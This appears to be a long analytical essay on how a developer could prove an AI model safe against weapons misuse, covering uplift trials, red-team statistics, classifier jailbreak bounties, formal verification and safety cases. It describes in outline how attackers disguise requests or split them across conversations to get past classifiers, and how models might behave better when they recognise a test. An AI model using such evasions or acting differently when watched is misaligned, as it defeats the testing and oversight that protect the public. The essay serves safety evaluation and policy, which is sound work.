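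The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 per cent credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true figure has a 95 per cent probability of lying in that range, given the statistical model and the data. They put the probability of any improvement at 85.5 per cent. For the three central tasks together, the estimate was 1.32, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

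Suppose 66 of every 1,000 novices would complete the central tasks with the internet alone, as in the trial. The interval implies that between 46 and 155 would complete them with AI. A regulator who would accept 70 but not 120 could not decide based on this evidence.

A proof-of-safety requirement makes the problem harder for the developer. In ordinary research, a trial that finds no significant difference leaves the assumption of no effect in place. Under a proof-of-safety requirement, the starting assumption is that the model may be dangerous, and the developer has to show that even the top of the confidence interval lies below some limit. If a model has no effect and 6.6 per cent of novices succeed either way, the standard formula gives a trial of more than 1,000 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a 50 per cent increase in the success rate with 95 per cent confidence.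 The trial by Hong and colleagues had about 76 people in each group.

The smaller results suggest that the models gave some help. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The researchers also split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The models were least useful in assembling DNA, where they often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because many laboratory techniques are easier to copy from a video than from text.

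It is hard to say how far these results apply to a real attack. The laboratory supplied equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain, and participants did not have to combine the tasks into one project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might get more help from the models than these participants did, 40 per cent of whom never uploaded an image to a model. The models have also changed. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new one during the trial, and the paper appeared six months after the last session.

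A company that releases models every few months cannot run a trial like this on each of them. A workable rule would have to let it cite trials of earlier models and then argue from exam scores that the new one is not much more helpful. That inference is risky. Before the trial, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were too high, but predictions about a later model could be too low.

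### What a run of clean tests proves

If a developer can't show that its model lacks a dangerous ability, it has to show that its safeguards hold. Suppose that each attack gets through with probability *p*, and that the attacks are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that *n* attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If testers make *n* attacks and none gets through, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any value of *p* that would have made such a clean result less than 5 per cent likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

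(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a hundred attacks all fail, testers can support a claim that at most about 3 per cent would get through, and with a thousand failures the limit drops to about 0.3 per cent. To support a limit of one in a million, they need about three million attacks (3 ÷ 0.000001) with no successes.

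One successful attack in the run raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and the testers would then need 4.7 million attacks. If the developer repairs the flaw instead, it must start the count again because the system has changed. The rule also has to cover test runs that the developer doesn't disclose. A system exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run, so a developer that secretly repeated the whole test 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one clean run to submit.

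Software can generate three million attacks, but it can't easily make them independent. If it rewords the same ten ideas, the developer has tested little more than ten ideas. Real attackers also adapt, so their chance of success rises as they keep trying, and an attack that works once will usually work again, for its inventor and anyone they tell. The 3/*n* bound applies to attacks drawn at random from the same pool as the test, so it doesn't cover a person looking for attacks outside that pool.

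### Forecasting rare failures

Counting successes also wastes information. Models choose their words partly at random, so a request that a model refuses a hundred times may get a dangerous answer on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, measured the probability of a dangerous answer to each request and used it to predict failures that had not yet happened.

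The researchers take a sample of, say, 1,000 requests, estimate the probability that each one produces the dangerous answer, and keep the ten highest probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*). According to extreme value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, the highest scores should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers fit a line to their ten points and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

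A request succeeds if it gets a dangerous answer. In practice, if *p* is the most dangerous request's probability of success, −ln *p* shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. Suppose the worst request in 100 succeeds once in 160,000 tries (−ln *p* = 12) and the worst in 1,000 succeeds once in 8,100 tries (−ln *p* = 9), so the factor is 0.75. The worst request in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 850 tries, and the worst in 100,000 about once in 160. A test of 1,000 requests would probably have turned up no dangerous answers, but extrapolating from it would have predicted some after release.

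Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on ten chemical and nine biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 requests. They then made forecasts from small samples of the requests and checked them against the rest. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. Across all settings, 72 per cent did. The forecasts underestimated the danger 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler statistical method. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes little computing to calculate. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of its tries.

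A developer could use such forecasts to find weak spots before release, but a regulator would find it hard to base a legal limit on them, because a tenfold error could turn a pass into a fail. Jones and colleagues extrapolated by no more than a factor of 1,000, while popular services handle billions of requests a day. Like the 3/*n* bound, their method also assumes that requests after release will resemble those in the test and that attackers will not adapt.

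### Testing safeguards against people who adapt

Developers pay people to attack their safeguards, to test them against attackers who adapt their methods. Anthropic has published detailed results for one safeguard, its constitutional classifiers. These are AI models, separate from the chatbot, that check conversations and block those in which a user seeks, or the chatbot gives, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written description of what to block and allow.

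Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post announcing the first version of the system, reported that a prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who set out to make the system cheaper and harder to beat, reported in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the updated version also increased the cost of running the model by 23 per cent.

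Cunningham and colleagues first looked for weaknesses in the 2025 design, which had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Attackers beat it by disguising the request, the answer or both, so that each looked harmless alone. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it, which passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers the model computes internally as it writes. The probe passes about 5.5 per cent of conversations to the larger classifier. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computing cost of the whole system at about 1 per cent.

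For each version, the company offered rewards to outside testers who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to a set of forbidden questions. The set had eight questions, all related to CBRN weapons. Another AI model graded the answers against a list of points that a full answer would contain. Under the grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, the grading model also checks whether an answer shows technical understanding and gives concrete steps. Cunningham and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if it scored at least half as many points as one from a model without safeguards. They called an attack "high-risk" if it got harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

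| Version | Attempts by testers | High-risk attacks found | Rate per 1,000 attempts | Share of live requests refused | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, request and answer checked separately | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer checked together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 28 |
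| Two stages with a probe (final version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version would have refused one request in 2,000 in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. Some of those requests were presumably attempts at misuse, so the share of harmless requests refused would be even lower. This low rate weakens the objection that effective safeguards must make a model useless to honest biologists. However, the rate among biologists could be much higher than the average over all traffic, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

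The evidence on robustness is less clear than the table suggests. If the final version were no better than the 2025 design, testers would have found 3.7 high-risk attacks on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The fall from 0.0187 to 0.0051 could therefore be luck. A separate test on about 7,000 stored conversations from earlier attacks supports the new design, because a probe and a classifier together stopped more than either did alone.

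A rate per attempt is also the wrong measure for a determined attacker, who needs to succeed only once. Four of the attacks on the 2025 design got answers to all eight questions, and the people who found them reported spending an average of 27 hours. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no attack that got all eight answers, though one tester found a high-risk attack after 30 hours. The draft rule would require 299 attempts of 100 hours each, none of which could succeed. Anthropic's testers did the equivalent of 17 such attempts, and the high-risk attack would probably have counted as a success.

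Test results for the two-stage version without a probe depended on who did the testing. No participant in the reward programme found an attack that got it to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Expert testers outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for the same version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A regulator who had seen only the first result would have thought the system safer than it was.

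The disguises attackers use can make a model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues tried two of the methods that had worked against the 2025 design on a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74 per cent correctly under normal conditions, but 32 per cent under one method and 49 per cent under the other. A novice who gets past the safeguards may therefore receive worse advice than the model could give. The researchers were not much reassured, because the gap between 32 and 49 per cent suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

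FAR.AI, a research organisation, measures safeguards by how much it would cost to defeat them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) reports its tests of four leading models, under identical conditions, for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. It defeated the safeguards of both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the costs across the four models differed by more than a factor of 100. Cost is a useful measure for a statute because a legislature can consider which attackers have $14,000 to spend. But a terrorist group could easily afford that sum, and once somebody publishes a method, everybody else can use it for almost nothing.

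### Models with published weights

None of these results would apply if Anthropic published Claude's weights, because users could run the model without the classifiers. For an open-weight model, testers therefore have to disregard the safeguards and find out what the model can do after a hostile user has modified it.

In a suitable test, a team would receive the model's weights, a computing budget and a collection of scientific papers. The team would remove the model's refusals, train it further on the subject being tested, connect it to a search engine and then repeat the exams. The resulting series of scores would show how much the model's dangerous ability increases with each additional sum spent. The trial by Hong and colleagues met some of these conditions, since participants used models without classifiers, but nobody had retrained the models to help them.

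A developer can make such a test easier to pass by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied this approach by filtering the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and concluded that the filtering gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. Training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so a little more training can bring the knowledge back out. If the relevant papers were never in the training data, an attacker has to teach the model the subject.

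Testers must still check for the limits of filtering. An attacker who has the missing papers can train the model on them, or paste them into a conversation and ask for an explanation. A model that reasons well about ordinary biology may also work out some of what its developer removed. The developer also has to choose the filter before training begins, months before anyone can test the finished model. If the filter missed something important, the developer may have to train again from the beginning.

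The testers also have to allow for methods that do not exist yet. A company that runs its model as a service can respond to a new attack by updating its classifiers. Once a model's weights are public, the model has to withstand any retraining method invented while copies remain in use. A proof-of-safety requirement for open-weight models should therefore leave a wide margin between what the testers could get the model to do and what the law forbids.

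### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests are reliable only if a model behaves the same way during testing as it does after release, and it may not. Test questions often have a recognisable style, and the model's training data may include descriptions of well-known tests. If the model can tell a test from real use, it may refuse harmful requests more often during the test, or score lower than it could on questions about dangerous subjects. Hernandez Delgado raised the same worry about law-following agents.

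The effect on the 3/*n* bound is easy to work out. Suppose that a model recognises a share *r* of the test requests and behaves perfectly on those, and that it never mistakes a real request for a test. If it fails on real requests with probability *p*, it fails in testing with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. After *n* clean trials, the testers can conclude only that

*p* ≤ 3/((1 − *r*)*n*).

If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, three million trials without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of one in 100,000 rather than one in a million. The developer would need thirty million such trials to support a limit of one in a million. If the model recognises every test, no number of trials is enough. The testers do not know what share of the tests the model recognises, and that share would be hard to estimate if the model hid its awareness.

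Some tests resemble real use less than others. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose to gain power or avoid being shut down, using multiple-choice questions written by the same model. They warned that the answers might not reflect what a model would do in a more open-ended situation. A multiple-choice question looks like a test, and real situations seldom come with two labelled options. The problem is smaller when testers attack a safeguard, because their attacks look much like a criminal's. Developers can also test on real traffic, as Anthropic did when it ran its final classifiers on a month of live requests. This shows how a system treats ordinary users, but the traffic may include very few people trying to build a weapon.

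### China's numerical pass marks

China already has a test with fixed pass marks, though it covers different harms. TC260, the government's cybersecurity standards committee, set the marks in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard (GB/T 45654-2025), builds on that document and keeps the same marks. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

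Both documents list 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism and spreading obscenity. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as disclosing trade secrets, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

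The provider then assembles three banks of questions and updates them at least once a month. The main bank must hold at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others. The second contains at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third contains at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". This third bank is meant to stop a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses to discuss politics at all. The provider draws questions at random from each bank and also checks samples of its training data.

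| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions from the main bank | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Questions that the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
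| Questions that the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

People and software check the answers to the questions in the main bank separately, and the model has to reach 90 per cent in both checks. Under the 2024 document, a provider may do the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. It submits the report when it files its service with the authorities. If the provider does its own assessment, the people responsible for the company, for the safety assessment and for the legal part of the assessment must sign the report. A provider that misses a requirement can still submit its report if it explains the shortfall and how it will fix it.

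The samples are large enough to show whether a model meets the pass marks. A model that gives unacceptable answers to 12 per cent of the main questions would have only about a 3 per cent chance of scoring 90 per cent on a sample of 1,000. But the pass marks are low. A service can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000, a rate 100,000 times higher than one in a million. If a model answers 5 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and each question is an independent trial, a person who asks 45 of them has a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. A government may accept that failure rate for rude or politically unwelcome remarks, but a test that allows it would be useless for preventing a model from giving instructions on making a weapon.

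Neither document requires questions about such instructions, so a Chinese chatbot could pass without anyone asking it about pathogens. TC260 tells providers to pay attention to the risk that AI could help create biological or chemical weapons, but sets no test for it. The 2025 standard's list of 31 risks does not mention these weapons, although a provider could place them under terrorism, national security or "other content prohibited by laws".

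The provider also writes the test questions and may grade its own model's answers. A pass is reasonable evidence that the service handled ordinary sensitive questions as the authorities wish on the day of the test, when nobody was trying to trick it. The people at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology who translated the Standardization Administration of China's standard doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter measures while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

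Another legislature could still borrow this structure for a test of weapons advice, with fixed sample sizes, a published pass mark and a penalty for refusing too much. An independent body would have to write the questions and keep them secret, since a developer that knows them can train its model to refuse only those. The law would also need to have skilled attackers test the model for a stated number of hours, because a fixed list of questions cannot adapt to the model's answers.

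## Building the argument that a model is safe

A developer needs an argument as well as test results to show that a model is safe enough to release. A tester may have needed 30 hours to get past a safeguard, but the danger also depends on how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much harm each success could do. The argument has to connect the test results to these factors. The law also has to specify whether a failed argument stops the developer from releasing the model or leaves the public exposed to a model that nobody has shown to be safe.

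### The burden of proof

A proof-of-safety requirement makes the developer show that a model is safe before releasing it. Drug regulation works similarly. A company that wants to sell a medicine has to run the trials and wait for approval, and regulators do not have to discover the side effects themselves. Under the alternative, evaluators would look for dangerous abilities, and the developer could release the model unless they found some.

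One argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that it has more money and specialists than an outside evaluator and knows the model better. If evaluators carry the burden, the developer benefits from every test that nobody has time to run. Another argument is that holding back a safe model delays its benefits by some months, while releasing a dangerous one could kill as many people as a pandemic. This second argument persuades only people who think the danger is likely enough to justify a delay, but the first gives anyone who wants the tests done a reason to assign them to the developer, which is best able to do them.

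In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) turn this into a procedure. A regulator names the categories of risk and sets an acceptable level for each, and the developer has to present evidence that its activities stay below every limit. Their illustrative limit is 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, compared with 1 in 10,000 for misinformation and 1 in 1,000 for economic shock. They give no time period for the biological limit, and a statute would need one. A risk of 1 in 100,000 per year adds up to about 1 in 1,000 over a century, while the same risk per day adds up to about 1 in 270 over a year.

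This approach is modeled on nuclear power, where a designer must show that damage to the reactor core would occur less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can test a reactor for that long, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and calculate how often enough parts would fail together to damage the core. If two backup systems each fail once in 1,000 demands, and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. The same calculation would apply to two filters on a chatbot only if the developer could show that they fail independently, because a disguised request that gets past one filter may well get past the other.

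Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and training, along with evidence about the company, such as its information security and emergency plans. To test whether a developer understands a model's internal workings, they suggest giving the developer perhaps 100 models that produce identical answers. An unknown number of these would disobey instructions if they inferred that nobody was paying attention, and the developer has to identify them from their internals alone. A developer that could do this reliably would have a good answer to the worry that models recognise tests. But Wasil and colleagues conceded in 2024 that research on model internals had not yet produced findings that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument.

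Opponents object that a burden of proof nobody can meet amounts to a ban. In 2024 there was good evidence that developers could not meet it. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) described methods for assessing the risk of general-purpose AI as not yet developed enough for good quantitative analysis. A developer asked that year to show a risk below 1 in 100,000 would have failed, however safe its model was. Researchers have since made numerical estimates for cyberattacks by feeding test scores and expert judgements into simulations, but these are still rough.

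The objection is to the standard of proof, which a legislature can choose separately from the party that has to meet it. Drug companies carry the burden of proof, yet regulators approve medicines with known side effects based on trial results. A legislature could likewise make AI developers responsible for the safety argument and accept a modest level of confidence. If the risk is so uncertain that no developer can estimate it, putting the burden on evaluators doesn't make the model any safer and leaves the public to bear the uncertainty.

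### Proof in the mathematical sense

A mathematical proof could meet even a very strict standard, because it covers cases that no tester has tried. Testing an addition program, for example, shows only that it gets the tested sums right, while a proof can show that it gets every sum right. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes using this approach with a small neural network that had learned to add. An automated tool converted the network's learned method into ordinary computer code. The researchers then used Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including numbers that never appeared in the network's training.

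Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to extend this to powerful AI. Software would carry a proof that it meets a formal specification, a precise statement of what it may and may not do. Chips would check the proof and run only software that had a valid one. Checking a proof is far easier than finding it and takes only a few hundred lines of code, so people could use a proof written by an AI system they did not trust. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the scheme to drug approval, but with automatic enforcement. Suppliers of sufficiently powerful hardware would have to make sure that it ran only code with a valid proof, a far stricter form of compute screening than checking customers' identities.

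Today's chatbots would probably not qualify. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the software they would allow to run will generally not consist of neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. They would use neural networks to discover useful methods, then have AI rewrite those methods as code that comes with a proof. To comply, a developer would have to replace its model. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the maintainer of a widely used software-testing tool doubts that explicit code will ever match machine learning at what machine learning does best. The adding network is weak evidence against that doubt, because people already knew how to write a program that adds.

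Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, offer a more flexible scheme. The 17 authors include Russell, Bengio, Tegmark and Omohundro. Their scheme has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

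One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that someone could use to make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept useful ones. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. For a given sequence, the verifier has to establish that the risk of harmful use is below a set limit. The AI system can remain a black box, because the verifier checks each output before anyone acts on it.

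Dalrymple and colleagues accept either an absolute proof or a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation as a guarantee. They rank verifiers from level 0, with no guarantee, to level 10, where people can read and check the whole proof. Ordinary testing is at levels 1 and 2. Strong guarantees begin at level 8, where the developer can calculate how much of the range of possible behaviour a test has left uncovered. They caution against relying on lower levels because users got round ChatGPT's safety measures within a day of its release, even though OpenAI had spent months evaluating it.

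The guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most an *ε* probability of being wrong at each step, and the proof covers *n* steps, the probability that the system will behave safely in reality is at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000 and a plan of 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability is only 37 per cent. Raising it to 99.9 per cent over the same plan would require an error rate of about 1 in a million.

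### What engineers have verified so far

Proof has had its largest successes with ordinary software. Tegmark and Omohundro cite seL4, the core of an operating system, whose verification they say took "gargantuan effort". The first verified version had about 8,700 lines of C code. Hardware designers also use proofs, but verifying a single arithmetic operation can take a lot of work. In 2023, engineers needed 7.5 hours of computing to prove that a design for floating-point arithmetic divides correctly at double precision.

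*Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that even a neural network with a few billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The parameters are also floating-point numbers, which computers round, so a proof that treats them as exact real numbers describes a slightly different system from the one that runs. Rounding does sometimes cause errors in practice.

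A correct program can still be part of a system that fails. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, gives the example of the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory proved that certain internal flaws would not make its software fail. Their proof did not cover the parachute, the weather or a defective transistor. Mars missions have failed about half the time, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes only about 20 per cent of the risk to software. Makers of self-driving cars also use formal methods on parts of their systems, but none has proved that its cars won't crash.

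### Objections to proving that a model is harmless

A proof of safety needs a formal definition of harm, and there is no accepted one. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful may depend on facts about the user and the world that no definition could list. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and consider requiring that a system never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but this would need a reliable way to identify a neural network's beliefs. A measurable stand-in for harm, such as the presence of certain words, may stop tracking harm once a system or an attacker starts working around it.

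They reply that a specification can be narrow. Without a general theory of harm, engineers could prove that a DNA synthesiser cannot make certain listed pathogens, or that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. They add that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, and that AI could help to draft such statements and find cases where two drafts conflict. The reply works for synthesisers, where a sequence either matches a listed one or does not. It works less well for the draft rule on weapons advice, which depends on whether an expert panel thinks an answer would enable a novice to complete a stage of work.

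The world model raises a harder problem. Dickson argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus would harm people would require physically simulating the virus and a full human body over years of simulated time. In 2022 researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell of two billion atoms for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also have to start from detailed measurements of a body. In 2024 scientists at Google had mapped about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data.

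A reader replied that Dickson had attacked an exaggerated version of the proposal, since recognising listed pathogens does not require simulating a body. That is a fair reply for the narrowest examples in Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. However, Tegmark and Omohundro wrote that an AI for biochemical design would produce only designs provably safe for humans, and Dickson's objection applies fully to that claim.

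Dalrymple and colleagues give two more general replies. First, a world model can include its own uncertainty, for example by allowing for every way a person might plausibly behave, so that the guarantee weakens where knowledge is poor. Second, every claim that a system is safe rests on assumptions about the world, and writing them down at least lets a regulator challenge them. Both points are right, but they don't help a developer meet a numerical limit. A realistic model of how people might misuse a chatbot's answers would include so much uncertainty that the verifier could guarantee very little.

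*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models in a form that software can analyse formally, and cites work that measured how far a learned model's simplifications departed from the original. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to make a learned world model safe. Errors can enter through its observations, its memory or the way it evaluates plans, and later updates can preserve them. A regulator who relied on such a model would therefore need a safety argument for the world model as well.

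Computer science also sets a theoretical limit, because no method can determine for every program whether running it would ever cause harm. If such a method existed, an engineer could add a harmful command to the end of any program, which the computer would reach only if the original program finished. The method would then reveal whether the original program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do that for every program. The same limit applies to a filter that assesses what a model's outputs mean when those outputs include code. Encrypted text causes a similar difficulty in practice, because without the key the text looks like random characters.

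Turing's result rules out a single checker that gives the right answer for every program, but engineers can still write particular programs that are easy to verify. A filter can always block whatever it can't read or can't prove safe, though it will then block some harmless code and text. A paper by Alfonseca and colleagues used computability theory to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from a Cambridge centre that studies extreme risks, notes that many popular accounts took the paper to rule out designing complex AI systems without unintended consequences. That reading goes too far, because if it were right, much of formal verification would be pointless too.

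People can also assemble a harmful result from harmless answers. If a dangerous project has 20 stages, a user might be able to ask about each as an ordinary student would, in separate conversations or from separate accounts. A verifier that checked one answer at a time could correctly pass all 20. Checking everything a user has asked would help, but the user could take half the questions to another company's model. A proof that covered this case would need a world model that included every other source the user might use.

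Tegmark and Omohundro propose putting safeguards at several points in the physical world. In their scenario, terrorists use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make the DNA and spread the virus with drones. Even if the AI gave them the design, a synthesiser that could not make listed pathogens might stop them, because they would need one to make the DNA. This seems to be the best use of formal proof against weapons, at least for pathogens already on a list. But the proof would be about the synthesiser, so a developer that must show its language model cannot help anyone make a weapon would still have no proof to submit.

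### How a safety case works

Developers who cannot offer a mathematical proof can offer a safety case, which safety-critical industries have long used. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) follows a British defence standard in defining a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still described the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as nascent.

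The writer begins with a main claim precise enough to be shown false, such as "releasing the model through our service adds less than a stated amount to the expected deaths from biological attacks each year". The claim "the model is safe" is too vague. The writer then breaks the main claim into smaller claims that would together make it true, breaks those down further where necessary, and supports each of the lowest-level claims with evidence, such as a test result, an expert's judgement or a company policy.

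A critic then has to try to defeat the argument. The critic can show that a piece of evidence is wrong or doesn't support its claim, or that the main claim could be false even if every smaller claim were true. The developer has to answer each challenge with new evidence, a safer design or a weaker main claim.

The argument can be short for a model that lacks a dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls this an inability case, and the main evidence for it is that the model fails tests of the ability. A critic might object that the testers left out a tool that users will have. If a model has the ability, the developer needs a control case, which must show that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low.

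### From attackers' effort to estimated risk

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, several of whom work at the AI Security Institute, wrote a control case for an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The case covers a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt. The developer trains the model to refuse, filters requests and answers, verifies users' identities and bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests. It also pays for reports of jailbreaks and retrains its models every 24 hours to resist new jailbreaks.

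The developer first measures how long it takes to get past these safeguards. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to know. Paid testers then try to get the answers using any wording they like, and they may split a request into parts and piece the answer together from several conversations. Each answer gets a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards). For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the hours spent. The developer doesn't ban anyone during these tests. Instead, a separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total for each ban that would have occurred.

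An "uplift model" converts the curves into risk. Let *a* be the number of attempts a year, *D* the expected damage from a successful one, *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time *t* that people put into an attempt, and *p*(*t*) the chance that an attempt of that length succeeds. The annual risk is

*R* = *aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*.

The developer calculates *R* for a world without the assistant and for a world with the protected assistant, using a different *p*(*t*) for each. The difference is the risk that the release adds. (The printed formula for the world without the assistant contains the success rate for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

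To find the success rate with safeguards, Clymer and colleagues assume that an attacker makes the same requests in the same order as with an unprotected model, but more slowly. If an attacker would make *Q* requests a day without safeguards, and getting past the safeguards for *r* requests takes *E*(*r*) extra days, then

p_post(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = p_pre(*r*/*Q*),

where p_pre is the chance of success without safeguards and p_post is the chance with them. Suppose that a person would make one request a day, and that each request takes two more days because of the safeguards. After 90 days that person has got as far as someone with an unprotected model would get in 30.

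The table uses an invented example with ten attempts a year, in which an unprotected model would give a 1.5 per cent chance of success after 120 days. With the safeguards in place, the 30-day attempts make only ten days' worth of progress, so they fail because the case assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.

| Time spent on the attempt | Attempts a year | Chance of success without AI | With an unprotected model | With a protected model |
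|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 6 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 90 days | 3 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 360 days | 1 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.013 | 0.086 | 0.018 |

Without safeguards, the model adds 0.073 successful attacks a year, or one every 14 years on average. With safeguards, it adds 0.005, or one every 200 years. If a successful attack would kill 10,000 people, releasing the protected model would add 50 expected deaths a year. The regulator then compares the added risk with the limit. If the limit were a 1 in 100,000 chance of a successful attack each year, the protected model's added risk would be 500 times the limit, even though the safeguards remove 93 per cent of the risk the model would otherwise add.

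The shape of the effort curve matters as much as its height. In the example, every request takes the attacker two extra days, but a universal jailbreak takes time to find only once. Someone who found one after 30 hours would lose about four working days and could use an effectively unprotected model for the remaining 86 days of a 90-day attempt. The developer's daily retraining is meant to prevent this, so the estimate depends heavily on whether it works.

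### Keeping the estimate valid after release

People may find a new jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards, months after the developer has argued that the model is safe. In Clymer and colleagues' plan, the developer therefore keeps testing, watches for jailbreaks that people share or sell, and fixes any rise in risk within a month, restricting access if necessary.

They checked whether a month is quick enough by simulating attempts that begin at random times and a universal jailbreak that suddenly appears. With example values, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because people partway through an attempt still had work to do. That leaves the developer two months to notice the problem and one to fix it. They acknowledge that the month is arbitrary. The argument fails for any attack that a novice could complete in a few days with a handful of answers.

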